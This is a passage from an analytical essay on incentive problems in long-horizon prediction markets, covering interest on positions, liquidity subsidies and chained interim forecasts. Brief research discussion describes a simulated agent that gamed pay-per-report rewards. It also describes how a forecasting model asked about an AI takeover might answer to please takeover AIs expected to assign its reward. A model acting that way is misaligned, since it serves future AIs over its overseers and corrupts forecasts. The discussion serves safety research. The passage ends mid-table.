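Both also pay interest on a position's current value rather than on what the trader paid for it. In Maresca's example, someone buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price then halves, so they earn interest on $250 instead of $500. On the 2046 question, a trader who is right long before everyone else could spend a decade earning interest on the reduced amount, while people on the popular side collect the difference in interest.

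Intrade had already tried a version of this, paying a bank rate on balances above $20,000, but its long-horizon prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that the threshold may have excluded too many people, or that the rate was too low for good traders. Someone who makes 2% per trade earns a little over 10% in five trades, but can't make those trades with money tied up in a distant question.

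Prices near certainty are closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, as expected if paying interest works. Gebele and Matthes treat this as suggestive, because the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. They add that rewarding only some markets could backfire. A trader who holds equal numbers of yes and no contracts in a rewarded market earns 4% with no exposure to the outcome. Traders who can do this might demand a bigger discount in other markets, including those on AI questions. Gebele and Matthes have not yet seen this effect clearly in the data.

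### Four hundred simulated markets

Maresca simulated 400 markets because, when he wanted to study long-running ones, none with a horizon much over a year and a half had both opened and resolved under the new interest payments. Each simulated market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 and each starting with $10,000. He instructed five of them that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other five that theirs was medium.

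The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%, which the traders didn't know. Each saw the results of 200 random draws made at that probability, so one might see 12 successes. They traded for ten rounds, then divided any remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one.

Maresca varied whether the event resolved in four days or two years, and whether positions earned interest at the safe rate or earned nothing. Each of the four combinations had 100 markets. Over two years, the safe investment returned 8% and the risky one 20% on average, while over four days both returned almost nothing.

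| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of final price, in points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Total trading | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |
| Final gap between buying and selling prices, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

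Without interest, moving the resolution date from four days away to two years away added 0.72 points to the average error. Interest removed 0.60 of those points, about 83%. Interest had a much larger effect on participation, raising the share of wealth in two-year markets from 16.9% to 61.6%.

The two-year traders who earned no interest traded almost as much as the four-day traders, though they finished with far less money in the market. They reduced their positions in the last rounds, shortly before choosing their outside investments, and Page and Clemen's model leaves out this kind of resale.

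Maresca had expected a much larger pricing error. His extension of Antweiler's model, which allows for the risky investment and for different attitudes to risk, gave a bias of about 6 points towards 50%. He concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because 0.72 is a change in the average size of the error and 6 is a shift in one direction. For example, if four-day prices were 2 points too high half the time and 2 points too low the other half, a shift of 2 points towards 50% could leave half of them 4 points out and the rest exactly right, so the average error would still be 2. The directional bias in the two-year markets could therefore have been larger than 0.72 points, but it can't have been larger than their average error of 2.8, which is less than half of what the model gave.

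Maresca also compares his result with a range of 4.7 to 10.9 points that he attributes to Page and Clemen's markets with more than 100 days to run. The lower figure matches the gap Page and Clemen report at 20 cents for all horizons combined, so it doesn't measure the long-horizon bias.

The 83% figure is less certain than it sounds. When Maresca measured error using the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, instead of his main measure, the price of the last trade, the effect of the longer horizon on the final error fell to 0.40 points and lost statistical significance. The reduction in error from paying interest was also not significant when averaged over all ten rounds. The effect on participation is much too large to be doubted on these grounds.

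The traders' information probably matters more than the choice of price. With 200 draws at a true probability of 5%, a typical trader's estimate is off by about 1.5 percentage points. The market could lose most of its traders' money and still have an accurate price, because any one trader's estimate is already close. On a real question about AI in 2046, knowledge is scattered and much of it is wrong, so losing participants could do more damage. Interest might therefore help more than it did in the simulation, but we can't tell from Maresca's results.

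In pilot runs, Maresca included traders with a low tolerance for risk, but he dropped them because they preferred the outside investments and rarely entered the market. His participation figures therefore describe the kinds of trader most willing to bet. Human traders may also react differently from the AI traders he used. Maresca argues that AI traders provide a clean test because they are rational, and the cost of locked-up money should deter rational people most. However, their trading instructions came with a reminder of the outside returns and of any interest, which few people on Kalshi receive before placing an order. The experiment's two-year horizon is also only a tenth of the wait until 2046.

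### Interest against a better alternative

If the trader's alternative is a savings account at 4%, then 4% interest from the platform cancels the cost of waiting and b returns to 1, however distant the question. If the alternative is the stock market at 10%, the same interest leaves a large gap. Assume for simplicity that the interest compounds inside the position until resolution and ignore risk. Over twenty years,

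b = (1.10/1.04)²⁰ ≈ 3.1

Interest lowers b substantially from 6.7 but leaves it well above 2, the level above which no price makes holding to the end worthwhile for both sides. With interest, b reaches 2 at about twelve years instead of about seven. Kalshi's traders can withdraw their interest as they receive it. If they could reinvest it at 10%, the effective b would be about 2.04 at a 4% interest rate, still slightly above 2.

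Supporters and sceptics of interest disagree mainly about whether 10% is the right comparison. Shares pay more than savings because they can fall a long way, and they tend to fall together. In standard portfolio theory, a small bet unrelated to the stock market doesn't add to that shared risk, so an investor should compare it with the safe rate. By that argument, 4% is enough. The argument is weaker for AI questions, whose answers could easily move share prices, and it doesn't apply to traders who could be earning 10% from short-term questions.

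Antweiler proposed going further than paying traders a savings rate. The market operator would invest their deposits in a diversified portfolio, with returns that reflect each trader's attitude to risk. Traders who would otherwise hold shares would then earn something like the return on shares, so they would give up little by betting on a question that resolves in 2046.

But the winner expects a dollar, and if the loser's 50 cents was in shares that have fallen by 30%, only 35 cents of it is left. A market could avoid this by pricing contracts in units of an investment fund. The buyer and seller would each put in half a unit, and the winner would take the whole unit, whatever it was worth by then. Traders who wanted to hold that fund anyway would give up no return by waiting.

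Prices in such a market can't be read directly as probabilities when the event affects the fund's value. Suppose a unit will be worth $6 in 2046 if AI reaches some milestone and $3 if it doesn't, and everyone thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. A yes contract pays out only if units are worth $6, so traders who care about dollars will give up two-thirds of a unit for it. The price is therefore 67%, although everyone believes the probability is 50%. That error is larger than most of those that investing the deposits is meant to correct.

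### Giving traders their money back early

Manifold has tried another approach with its play money, lending traders part of their stake while a question is still open so that they can bet it elsewhere. In principle, this could do more than paying interest. If a platform lent back 2% of the remaining stake each day, a trader would have half of it back after five weeks and about 97% after six months, so even a twenty-year question would tie up very little of the stake for most of its duration.

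The case against loans is that a trader's stake also has to cover their losses. Suppose someone puts Ṁ1,000 into the 2046 question, borrows Ṁ970 against it and loses that on another bet. If the price of the first position then halves, they have Ṁ500 and owe Ṁ970, and they may prefer to abandon the account. By borrowing against each new bet, they could build up positions worth more than thirty times their original money. Bad forecasters normally have less to bet with as they lose money. On distant questions they already lose it slowly, and loans let them keep betting in the meantime.

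Manifold can create mana at no cost and absorb some unpaid debts. A real-money exchange would have to find dollars to lend and would want interest on them, probably at more than the savings rate because traders might default. Waiting would then still cost the trader money, in interest paid to the lender.

Polymarket has a safer way to release money on some questions with several possible answers, because it returns only what the trader is certain to receive. Suppose exactly one of three companies will be first to reach some AI milestone. A trader who holds a "no" contract on company A and another on company B is sure to win at least one of them. Polymarket lets the trader exchange the pair for a dollar now and a "yes" contract on company C, which pays if C is first, since both "no" contracts would then have won.

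The saving grows with the number of answers. With ten years to go at 4%, a "no" contract that is certain to pay out should trade about 32 cents below a dollar on an ordinary yes/no question. On a question with eight answers, the discount would average under 5 cents per contract for a trader who could rule out seven of them. Consistent with this, Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts on Polymarket traded closer to a dollar in convertible questions, and generally closest in those with the most answers. A plain yes/no question has nothing to convert, so money staked on the 2046 question would stay locked up. An organiser could instead ask in which of several periods the event will first happen, with "not by 2046" as the last answer. Traders who had ruled out most of the periods could then take much of their money back straight away.

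## The view that someone must pay for liquidity

Interest can remove the cost of waiting, but a trader still needs someone to trade with. The forecaster who believes the probability is 60% can't profit from a 50-cent price on the 2046 question if nobody is offering to sell at 50 cents. Maresca describes the long-horizon problem as a shortage of liquidity as well as a loss of accuracy. Supporters of subsidised liquidity think this shortage will persist because anyone who supplied the liquidity would expect to lose money. They conclude that whoever wants the forecast has to cover those losses.

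### Why a thin market stays thin

Few traders bother with a market that has few other traders. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) describes this as a "chicken and egg" problem. Leaving an order in an empty market also reveals the trader's opinion, with little chance of profit.

A professional market maker could break the deadlock by always quoting two prices, a higher one for buyers and a lower one for sellers, and earning the difference, called the spread. But some customers will know more than the market maker. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that such customers are enough to create a spread, even if the market maker doesn't mind risk and makes no profit.

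Suppose everyone starts from 50% on the 2046 question. Half of the traders have done research and now believe either 60% or 40%, and the other half buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the answer. The dealer can't tell them apart. A buyer is equally likely to be someone with good reason to believe 60% or someone who knows nothing new, so the contract is worth 55 cents on average when somebody wants to buy it. A dealer who charges less than that loses money over time, and so does one who pays sellers more than 45 cents. If only one trader in ten had done research, the two prices would be 51 and 49 cents.

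The researchers' profits come from the casual traders, who lose an average of 5 cents per contract. Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Components of the bid/ask spread*, call the extra width of the spread its adverse-selection component. If casual traders get tired of paying it and leave, researchers make up more of the remaining customers and the dealer has to widen the spread again. With only researchers left, the dealer would have to charge 60 cents, and the forecaster who believes 60% would gain nothing by buying.

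In Albert Kyle's model, also from 1985, the price moves in proportion to the balance of buying and selling, and there is no spread. If the typical amount of uninformed trading halves, an order of a given size moves the price twice as far, and an informed trader can expect to earn half as much. Traders therefore earn little from researching a specialist question that attracts few casual traders, however good their research is.

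Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey took this reasoning to its limit in their 1982 no-trade theorem. Suppose the forecaster offers to buy a yes contract for 55 cents from someone who believes the chance is 50%. The offer is evidence for yes, so that person should raise their own estimate and lose interest in selling. One side can gain only what the other loses, so two people who reason correctly from the same starting beliefs can't both expect to win the same bet. If they have already insured themselves against the risks they care about, they have no other reason to trade.

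Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, concludes that ordinary prediction markets have an "irrational participation" problem. They depend on people who trade when they shouldn't, or who bet to show off their expertise, and a new market may only draw such people away from an existing one. The theorem describes busy markets poorly, partly because real people start from different assumptions, and few subjects divide people's assumptions as much as AI does. But the researcher's profit still has to come from somebody. On some AI questions it might come from people buying insurance, such as a programmer who accepts a slightly bad price on a contract that pays out if AI takes over programming, though few people would tie up money until 2046 for that.

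### What twenty years do to a market maker

Hanson points out that someone who leaves an offer standing for a long time risks losing money when news arrives. Suppose a maker on the 2046 question offers to buy 1,000 contracts at 49 cents and to sell 1,000 at 51. An AI company then announces a breakthrough, and everyone who reads about it agrees that yes is now worth 70 cents. The first person to reach the market buys all 1,000 contracts at 51, and the maker loses $190.

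The maker earns 2 cents each time one customer buys and another sells, so recovering the loss takes 9,500 such pairs, or more than two and a half years at ten pairs a day. Quoting 45 and 55 instead would reduce the loss to $150 and the number of pairs to 1,500, but fewer people would trade at those prices. On a busy market, the maker could recover the $190 loss from a single afternoon of casual trading.

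These orders also tie up $980, or $490 on each side. Unless the exchange pays interest, the maker forgoes $39 a year in interest at 4%, equal to the earnings from another 1,960 pairs.

A maker can cancel the orders when news breaks, but only by watching the question for twenty years. If more customers buy than sell, the maker also builds up a position. Feil and Nendel (2026), in *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets*, worked out how a maker should adjust quotes to limit the risk from price changes while holding the position and from the all-or-nothing payment at resolution. In their simulations, the best strategy was much less risky than always quoting for the highest immediate expected gain, and only slightly less profitable. However, prices in their model move continuously until resolution, so it leaves out the sudden announcements that cause most of the maker's losses on a quiet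 question.

### Hanson's automated market maker

Hanson's solution is a program that will always trade, funded by a sponsor who expects to lose money on it. The program uses a proper scoring rule. Anyone can replace the current forecast with their own, and when the question resolves they receive the score of their forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. In effect, each forecaster pays off the previous one, so the sponsor owes only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's, however many people took part.

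Because the sponsor expects to lose, traders as a group can expect to win, so the no-trade theorem no longer applies. A person with information can also trade without waiting for another trader.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, favors the version based on the log score. Traders experience it as an ordinary market with contracts on each of n possible answers. If q₁ to qₙ are the numbers of contracts they hold on each answer, the total they have paid is the rise since the start in a cost function:

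C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

The current price of answer i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

The sponsor chooses b, which sets how many contracts it takes to move the price. (This b is unrelated to the one in Page and Clemen's model of waiting.) If all n answers start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n.

If the 2046 question has b = 1,000 and a starting price of 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most 1,000 × ln 2, or $693. The forecaster who believes the chance of yes is 60% buys until the price reaches 60 cents, which means buying about 405 contracts for $223, an average of 55 cents each. They gain $182 if the answer is yes and lose the $223 if it is no. With a 60% chance of yes, their expected gain is about $20, or 9% of the stake.

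A 9% return over twenty years is less than half a percent a year. The first contract offers the best return, an expected gain of 10 cents on a 50-cent stake, but that is still under 1% a year. A sponsor can't improve the rate by putting in more money, because raising b increases the stake and the gain in the same proportion.

| b | Sponsor's largest possible loss | Trader's stake | Expected gain | Return over the whole period |
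|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $693 | $223 | $20 | 9% |
| 10,000 | $6,931 | $2,231 | $201 | 9% |
| 25,000 | $17,329 | $5,579 | $503 | 9% |

The subsidy therefore can't make up for twenty years of lost interest. A trader who could earn 4% elsewhere is inside the no-trade region at 50 cents and won't trade, however large b is. If the platform also pays 4% on positions, the trader loses nothing by leaving the stake there, and what matters is whether the expected profit in dollars covers the cost of research. Ten hours of research at $50 an hour costs $500 whatever the size of the bet, and b = 25,000 would just cover it. A distant question probably needs both interest to compensate traders for waiting and a subsidy to compensate them for research.

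Even then, the market rewards only research that changes the price. Someone who spends ten hours and concludes that 50% was right earns nothing, although the sponsor might be glad to know. If a headline moves the reasonable estimate from 60% to 90%, whoever buys first can expect to make $226 at b = 1,000, eleven times what the original researcher expected.

Corrections to small probabilities also earn very little. In a contract on an AI catastrophe with b = 1,000, raising the price from 2% to 3% costs $10 and has an expected gain of about $2 for someone who thinks the probability is 3%. Lowering it from 3% to 2% has a similar expected gain for someone who thinks the probability is 2%, but ties up $405. Chen and Pennock proved that if two market makers have the same cap on losses, neither can be more liquid than the other at every price. They describe an alternative to Hanson's rule that is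 more liquid near 0% and 100% and less liquid in between, which would suit a question about a disaster better.

The sponsor's cost also depends on the starting price. Hanson advises setting it at the sponsor's own estimate, which minimises the expected cost. For a sponsor who believes 90%, the expected cost is at most $325 at b = 1,000, but the sponsor could lose up to $2,303 if the answer is no. The $693 limit applies only when the price starts at 50%.

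### Paying people to leave orders standing

The large exchanges no longer rely on this kind of program. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, where people post their own prices and can change them at any moment. The exchanges pay some of these people to keep posting prices.

Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* go to orders close to the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Polymarket sets a maximum distance for each market and scores each order by

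((maximum distance − actual distance) / maximum distance)² × size

If the maximum distance from the midpoint is 3 cents, an order 1 cent away earns 44% of full credit and one 2 cents away earns 11%. Polymarket samples the orders once a minute and divides each market's reward every day. When the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, someone who quotes on only one side gets a third of the credit. Outside that range, they get none.

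Under Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*, the exchange samples orders every second and pays between $1 and $1,000 per market per day. A second counts only if both sides of the market have enough contracts on offer to meet a target, which Kalshi sets between 100 and 20,000. If the market meets the target 80% of the time during a period with a $100 reward, Kalshi pays out $80. A trader who placed all the orders on both sides would collect the full $80.

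These rewards have a big advantage for distant questions, because makers receive them within days or weeks instead of in 2046. Suppose Kalshi listed the 2046 question and paid the minimum of $1 a day. A maker with 10,000 contracts on each side, at 49 and 51 cents, would have $9,800 tied up and earn $365 a year, or 3.7%, before any profit from the spread. But if the price jumped from 50 to 70 cents, that maker would lose $1,900, more than five years of rewards.

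The payments also don't depend on accuracy. Both exchanges measure how far a maker's offers are from prices in the market's own order book, so a maker can collect for years by quoting around a stale price that nobody challenges. Standing offers, even good ones, help forecasting only if someone with information accepts them.

In practice, exchanges put most of their effort to support liquidity into markets that resolve much sooner. Under Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*, trading firms bid to support particular groups of markets. The June 2026 list had nine groups, including hourly weather in New York, 15-minute cryptocurrency prices, gasoline prices and words that Donald Trump might say. Each had one or two providers. Polymarket once set aside an extra $1 million for cryptocurrency markets in August, and $550,000 of it went to markets lasting five minutes. Exchanges earn fees from trading,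 so they have little commercial reason to spend the same money on a question that few people trade.

Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, reports that Kalshi has an affiliated market maker, Kalshi Trading, and offers exclusive perks to outside trading firms and hedge funds that supply liquidity. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?*, reports that Jump Trading and Susquehanna are among the few firms experimenting with prediction markets, while most hold off because of patchy liquidity and legal worries. Baird-Remba's companion piece, *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, describes trades in contracts on financial events moving prices far more than they should. Those contracts interest professional investors more than almost anything else on the exchanges, so a question about AI in 2046 would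 probably attract even less liquidity.

Some of the largest trades don't reach the exchanges. *Big investors turn to off-exchange prediction markets* (St. Clair, 2026) reports private deals of up to $10 million. These deals may suit the investors, but they add nothing to the liquidity that other traders see.

Exchanges have also paid people just for trading. Kalshi ran a cashback scheme from September 2025 that paid people more if they traded more. Such schemes invite wash trading, where someone trades with themselves to collect the reward. CFTC staff warned exchanges about this in August 2026 (O'Boyle, 2026, *CFTC Says Some Prediction Market Incentive Programs Are ‘Substantially Deficient’*). Wash trades would make a market on a distant question look busy without adding information about the answer.

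### Do subsidies make prices more accurate?

No exchange seems to have published the results of subsidising some questions at random and comparing their accuracy with the rest. Kalshi could easily run this experiment, since it already chooses a daily reward for each market.

Comparisons between existing markets are hard to interpret. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's prices for the 2024 US presidential and Senate races were more accurate than every poll-based model, but its prices for individual House districts were not. The paper attributes the House markets' poor accuracy to low volume, which left traders little to gain. That fits the case for subsidies, but those markets were also open for only six days, so traders had little time to correct mistakes.

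Another comparison from the same election, however, favors a smaller exchange. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a finding that PredictIt, which tightly limits positions, was more accurate than both Kalshi, at 78%, and Polymarket, at 67%, although Polymarket had $2.4 billion of trading. These percentages measure how often a market favored the right outcome, so a price of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives* uses scores that account for confidence, and on those Polymarket did slightly better than Kalshi in every state. The ranking of Polymarket and Kalshi depends on the measure, and neither comparison separates the effect of liquidity from that of differences in users and rules.

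Manifold's automated market maker lets people trade at any time, yet its long-running AGI question drew only 23 traders. Play money may partly explain the low participation, but this is a small piece of evidence that liquidity alone is not enough to attract many traders.

The most relevant simulation comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*. A sponsor with a fixed budget supported up to 60 contracts on when datasets would be released, and AI agents and slower traders bought and sold them for 12 days. Chen and colleagues then made one part of the market ideal at a time, in 40 simulated worlds, and measured the change in an overall score for how well the market worked:

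| Part made ideal | Gain if improved first | Gain if improved last |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | 0.37 | 0 |
| Information | 0.09 | 0.33 |

In the simulation, better information did little good while traders couldn't act on it, so liquidity was the first thing to fix. But once everything else worked well, more liquidity added nothing. If the same holds for questions about 2046, a subsidy would help most where people already know something useful but can't find anyone to trade with. Where nobody knows much, the money would be better spent on research. The simulation doesn't show which of these situations describes AI questions, and its contracts lasted less than two weeks.

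The same experiment also showed a risk of paying for activity. When the sponsor paid an agent for each report it filed about the datasets, instead of for new evidence, the agent kept filing the same information. The number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per world.

Laboratory work hasn't settled the matter either. Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009), in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, compared the accuracy of a market maker with that of ordinary markets and of individuals paid by a scoring rule, but they didn't compare larger and smaller subsidies on a question that takes years to resolve. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) predicts that professional market makers will improve forecasts less clearly than they improve the prices at which people can trade. Its detailed plan for testing this has so far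 been run only on synthetic data.

### Paying at the start or every year

A sponsor who sets up Hanson's market maker pays once. Until the question resolves, traders' payments cover anything the market maker owes to people who sell early, so the sponsor needs the $693 only in 2046. At 4%, $316 invested today would grow to that amount. To pay interest on positions as well, the sponsor would have to put in the full $693 now. The interest on that sum and on the traders' money would then cover the interest owed at any price.

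The total is small for twenty years of forecasting. Even if traders end up certain of the answer, together they can expect to earn at most $693 from the sponsor, or less than $3 a month. Kalshi's minimum reward of $1 a day would cost about $7,300 over the same period. Traders may also earn much of the one-off subsidy early. If the price reaches 95% after ten years, at most about $199 of expected reward remains for everyone who keeps the price up to date in the second decade.

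A sponsor may not want to spend the subsidy on people who read the news first. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) describes market makers that reduce liquidity over time, either gradually or when information is about to become public, without raising the sponsor's maximum loss. This works for scheduled events, such as the publication of test results, but it wouldn't stop someone from profiting from a surprise announcement.

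Long questions also give people many chances to trade, which can make it profitable to withhold information. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, describes an expert who receives one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public receives one on Monday. If two different clues together reveal the answer, the expert may do better by hiding the first, so that the public can't work out the answer on Monday. Ban proposes multiplying each forecast's score by a factor that falls over time, so that early forecasts earn more. In most settings, if the factor falls steeply enough, forecasters do best by reporting honestly and promptly, and the sponsor's loss stays limited. However, the sponsor then pays less for forecasts in later years, when someone still has to keep the forecast current.

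Chen and colleagues suggest spreading a fixed budget over a contract's life according to when evidence arrives. A simple version for the 2046 question would add liquidity with b = 50 every January, instead of b = 1,000 at the start. Near a price of 50%, each addition would put about $35 of the sponsor's money at risk. Forecasters would always have something new to earn, but the first forecaster's expected earnings would fall from $20 to $1, too little to justify ten hours of research.

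Yearly payments also depend on someone continuing to make them. Kalshi's liquidity rewards are due to end on January 1, 2027. Kalshi sets them for periods of at most 31 days and can change them at any time. Polymarket had reduced its interest on selected long-running positions from 4% to 3.25% by July 2026, according to Feil and Nendel. CFTC staff also look more favorably on incentives with short, fixed terms, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope*. A market maker deciding whether to support the 2046 question could count on a few weeks of rewards, after which the exchange would decide each month, some 240 times, whether to continue them.

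## The view that forecasts should be scored before the outcome is known

Interest and liquidity rewards pay forecasters while they wait for a question to resolve in 2046, but forecasters still have to wait until then to be paid for being right. Interim scoring would pay them sooner by comparing each forecast with next year's aggregate forecast or with the outcome of an earlier event that correlates with the distant one.

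### A chain of yearly forecasts

*Higher-Order Forecasts* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about forecasting other forecasts. One commenter suggested using a chain of these forecasts for questions about 2050. Forecasters would predict next year's forecast, which would itself be a prediction of the following year's, and so on until the last group predicted the outcome.

The idea rests on the law of iterated expectations, a rule of probability. Under this rule, people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move their forecasts in a known direction on average. Suppose the forecaster who puts the 2046 question at 60% thinks a year of news is equally likely to leave them at 75% or 45%, which averages to 60%. If the average were 65%, they would have a reason to say 65% now.

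A squared-error score encourages people to report that average, for the same reason that the Brier score encourages honesty about an outcome. If x is the report and A is next year's aggregate,

E[(x − A)²] = (x − E[A])² + variance of A

The best report is therefore the expected aggregate. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) uses the same property to argue that a market price reflecting all the information in the public forecasts, and more, should have a squared error no larger than theirs. Scoring the absolute difference between x and A would be a mistake because it rewards reporting the median. If next year's aggregate has an 80% chance of being 45% and a 20% chance of jumping to 95% after a breakthrough, its mean is 55% but its median is 45%.

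A forecaster who trusts next year's crowd to be honest, and to know at least as much as they do, should therefore report their own probability for 2046. Here is how the first two rounds and the last might go:

| Round | Forecasters predict | Crowd | Forecaster | Result | Crowd's squared error | Forecaster's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | the December 2027 aggregate | 50% | 60% | 56% | 0.0036 | 0.0016 |
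| December 2027 | the December 2028 aggregate | 56% | 62% | 50% | 0.0036 | 0.0144 |
| December 2045 | the outcome | 85% | 95% | yes | 0.0225 | 0.0025 |

When the organiser collects the second round of forecasts, it learns the result for the first round and pays the first-round forecasters. The seventeen rounds from 2028 to 2044 work the same way, and only the 2045 forecasters have to wait for the event.

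Prizes would have to reward improvement on the current aggregate forecast. Next year's aggregate is usually close to this year's, so a sponsor who paid $100 times one minus the squared error would give about $99 to anyone who copied this year's.

How quickly the chain could identify good forecasters depends on how far the aggregate moves in a year. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (2026) includes a simple model of Kalshi prices in which the variance of the next change is p(1 − p) divided by the time left. For a question at 60% with twenty years to go, the typical movement in a year is about 11 points. This is far smaller than the final jump to 0% or 100%, so luck matters less. The forecaster with a 10-point edge, who needed about 400 resolved questions to stand out from the crowd, would need only about 20 and could have the results in a year.

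That assumes the crowd adopts their view within the year. Interim scoring pays well only for insights that other people will soon share. If the crowd moves only a fifth of the way, the best prediction of the next aggregate is 52%, the expected improvement on each question falls from 0.01 to 0.0004, and the number of questions needed rises to about 480. At $100 per point of squared error, the research on the 2046 question would earn 4 cents next year, while waiting until 2046 would earn a dollar, which is worth 46 cents today.

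### Selling a position early

Traders who plan to resell after a year also only need to predict next year's price. With Hanson's market maker at b = 1,000, the forecaster paid $223 for 405 contracts. If the price reached 70 cents after a year, the forecaster could sell them all for about $266, a profit of about $43.

Another commenter on *Higher-Order Forecasts* argued that ordinary markets therefore already do what a chain would do, and that a chain wouldn't help where a market has too few traders for people to sell their positions, because people would have little reason to expect the next forecast to be accurate. This seems about half right. A sponsor can score forecasts without finding anyone to take the other side, so a chain could pay people on a question with no trading at all, but only if next year's forecasters are accurate enough to be worth predicting.

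*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes a series of separate yearly markets, each of which resolves according to whether the next one leans towards yes or no. A reader pointed out the flaw using the question of whether a die rolled in 2030 will land on 6. The chance is 17%, so every market before the roll should stay below 50%. A contract that pays if the next market leans towards yes is therefore worth nothing, and its price doesn't show the 17% probability that the series was meant to find.

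Paying out in proportion to the next market's price would fix that, but it wouldn't remove the cost of locked-up money. At 4% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth 96 cents. The contract before it pays out that 96 cents after a year of its own, so it's worth 92 cents when it opens. The first of twenty such contracts is worth 46 cents, the same as a single contract on the 2046 question. A ladder of real-money markets therefore still needs to pay interest on positions. Forecasters who compete for a sponsor's prizes don't have this problem, because they stake no money.

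### Recursive forecasting with AI models

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a version of the chain for AI forecasters in April 2026. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun considers a model that pursues only rewards it will receive soon after answering. Developers can train such a model by rewarding accuracy on questions that resolve within a month. On longer questions, they may have to reward whatever looks good to a grader now, which would teach the model to write impressive arguments instead of accurate forecasts.

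Arun's example is an election on November 7, 2032. On August 7, the developers ask the model what it will say on September 7 about its October 7 forecast. On September 7, they ask what it will forecast on October 7 and use the answer to reward the August one. On October 7, they ask who will win, and a month later they use the result to settle the final reward. They also explain this arrangement to the model. If the August model could predict a mistake in the September answer, the September model would have a reason to avoid it, so the best strategy at every step is to aim for the truth.

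The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard way of training AI systems in which each estimate moves part of the way towards the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (next estimate − old estimate)

With α at 0.1, an August forecast of 50% would move up to 51% if the September forecast were 60%. But Arun mainly hopes to get a model that can already forecast well to make the effort, which might work even before any training on the chain.

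The starting assumption about short horizons is realistic. In *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains AI forecasters on real events, the median training question has a horizon of 8 days. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) instead trains a model on judgments of its reasoning, with the outcomes deliberately withheld. Arun worries about this kind of reward, though it does not necessarily produce bad forecasts.

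Arun reports no experiment, and nobody seems to have published a test of the chain since. The closest practice in AI forecasting is using market prices in place of outcomes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored a system on 1,750 open markets by comparing its forecasts with their current prices. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only to match market forecasts can hardly beat the market. Using next year's price as the target would partly avoid this, because a model could beat today's market by anticipating the news. Some evidence suggests that later prices are good targets. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), the latest market price beat every trained model on both Brier and log scores. But those markets have since resolved, so the result is little evidence of how good a 2027 price would be on a question about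 2046.

The developers must also control the rewards until the final one is given. If they ask about an AI takeover, the model may predict that the AIs that take over will assign the final reward, and give the answer those AIs would reward. Arun suggests using the method mainly for events that should resolve well before any takeover. Forecasts can also influence what happens. In one of his scenarios, several AI companies each speed up because they read a forecast that their competitors will.

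### Errors that repeat at every link

Some errors enter the chain of forecasts only once. A model with little information about elections will make a poor final forecast, and its earlier forecasts will be about as poor. But an optimistic model that predicts its later forecasts will also be optimistic can add a little more optimism at every link. Arun notes that such a bias can grow linearly under the Brier score and exponentially under the log score.

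With squared error, a constant pull towards yes raises each forecast by a fixed amount, so one percentage point a year adds up to 20 points over the 2046 chain. With the log score, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), so a small probability grows by a roughly constant percentage. A 1% chance of catastrophe that grew by 5% at each link would reach about 2.7% after 20 links.

Arun answers that biased forecasts fail to match the next ones, and training penalises the mismatch. This correction would be very slow on a single question, because a drift of one point a year is hard to see among ordinary yearly movements of 11 points. Detecting it with any confidence would take about 480 yearly comparisons, and the 2046 question provides only 20. An AI developer could run hundreds of chains of forecasts at once and find the drift in a year or two, but a human platform would struggle to find enough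 forecasters.

### When forecasters predict fashion

The economist Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Yearly scoring could turn forecasting into a similar contest. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, show that asset markets can work this way even when everyone reasons correctly.

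The law of iterated expectations holds for one person, but generally not for the average of a crowd whose members know different things. Suppose everyone has seen the same public evidence, pointing to a value y, and each person also has a private clue. The clues are individually unreliable but average out to the truth, θ. If people give their own clue a weight of w, their average estimate of the truth is (1 − w)y + wθ. When they instead predict the average estimate, they know that everyone has seen the public evidence and that nobody else has their clue, so they lean further towards y. After k steps of predicting predictions, the average is

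(1 − wᵏ)y + wᵏθ

| Links in the chain | Weight left on private clues if w = 50% | If w = 90% |
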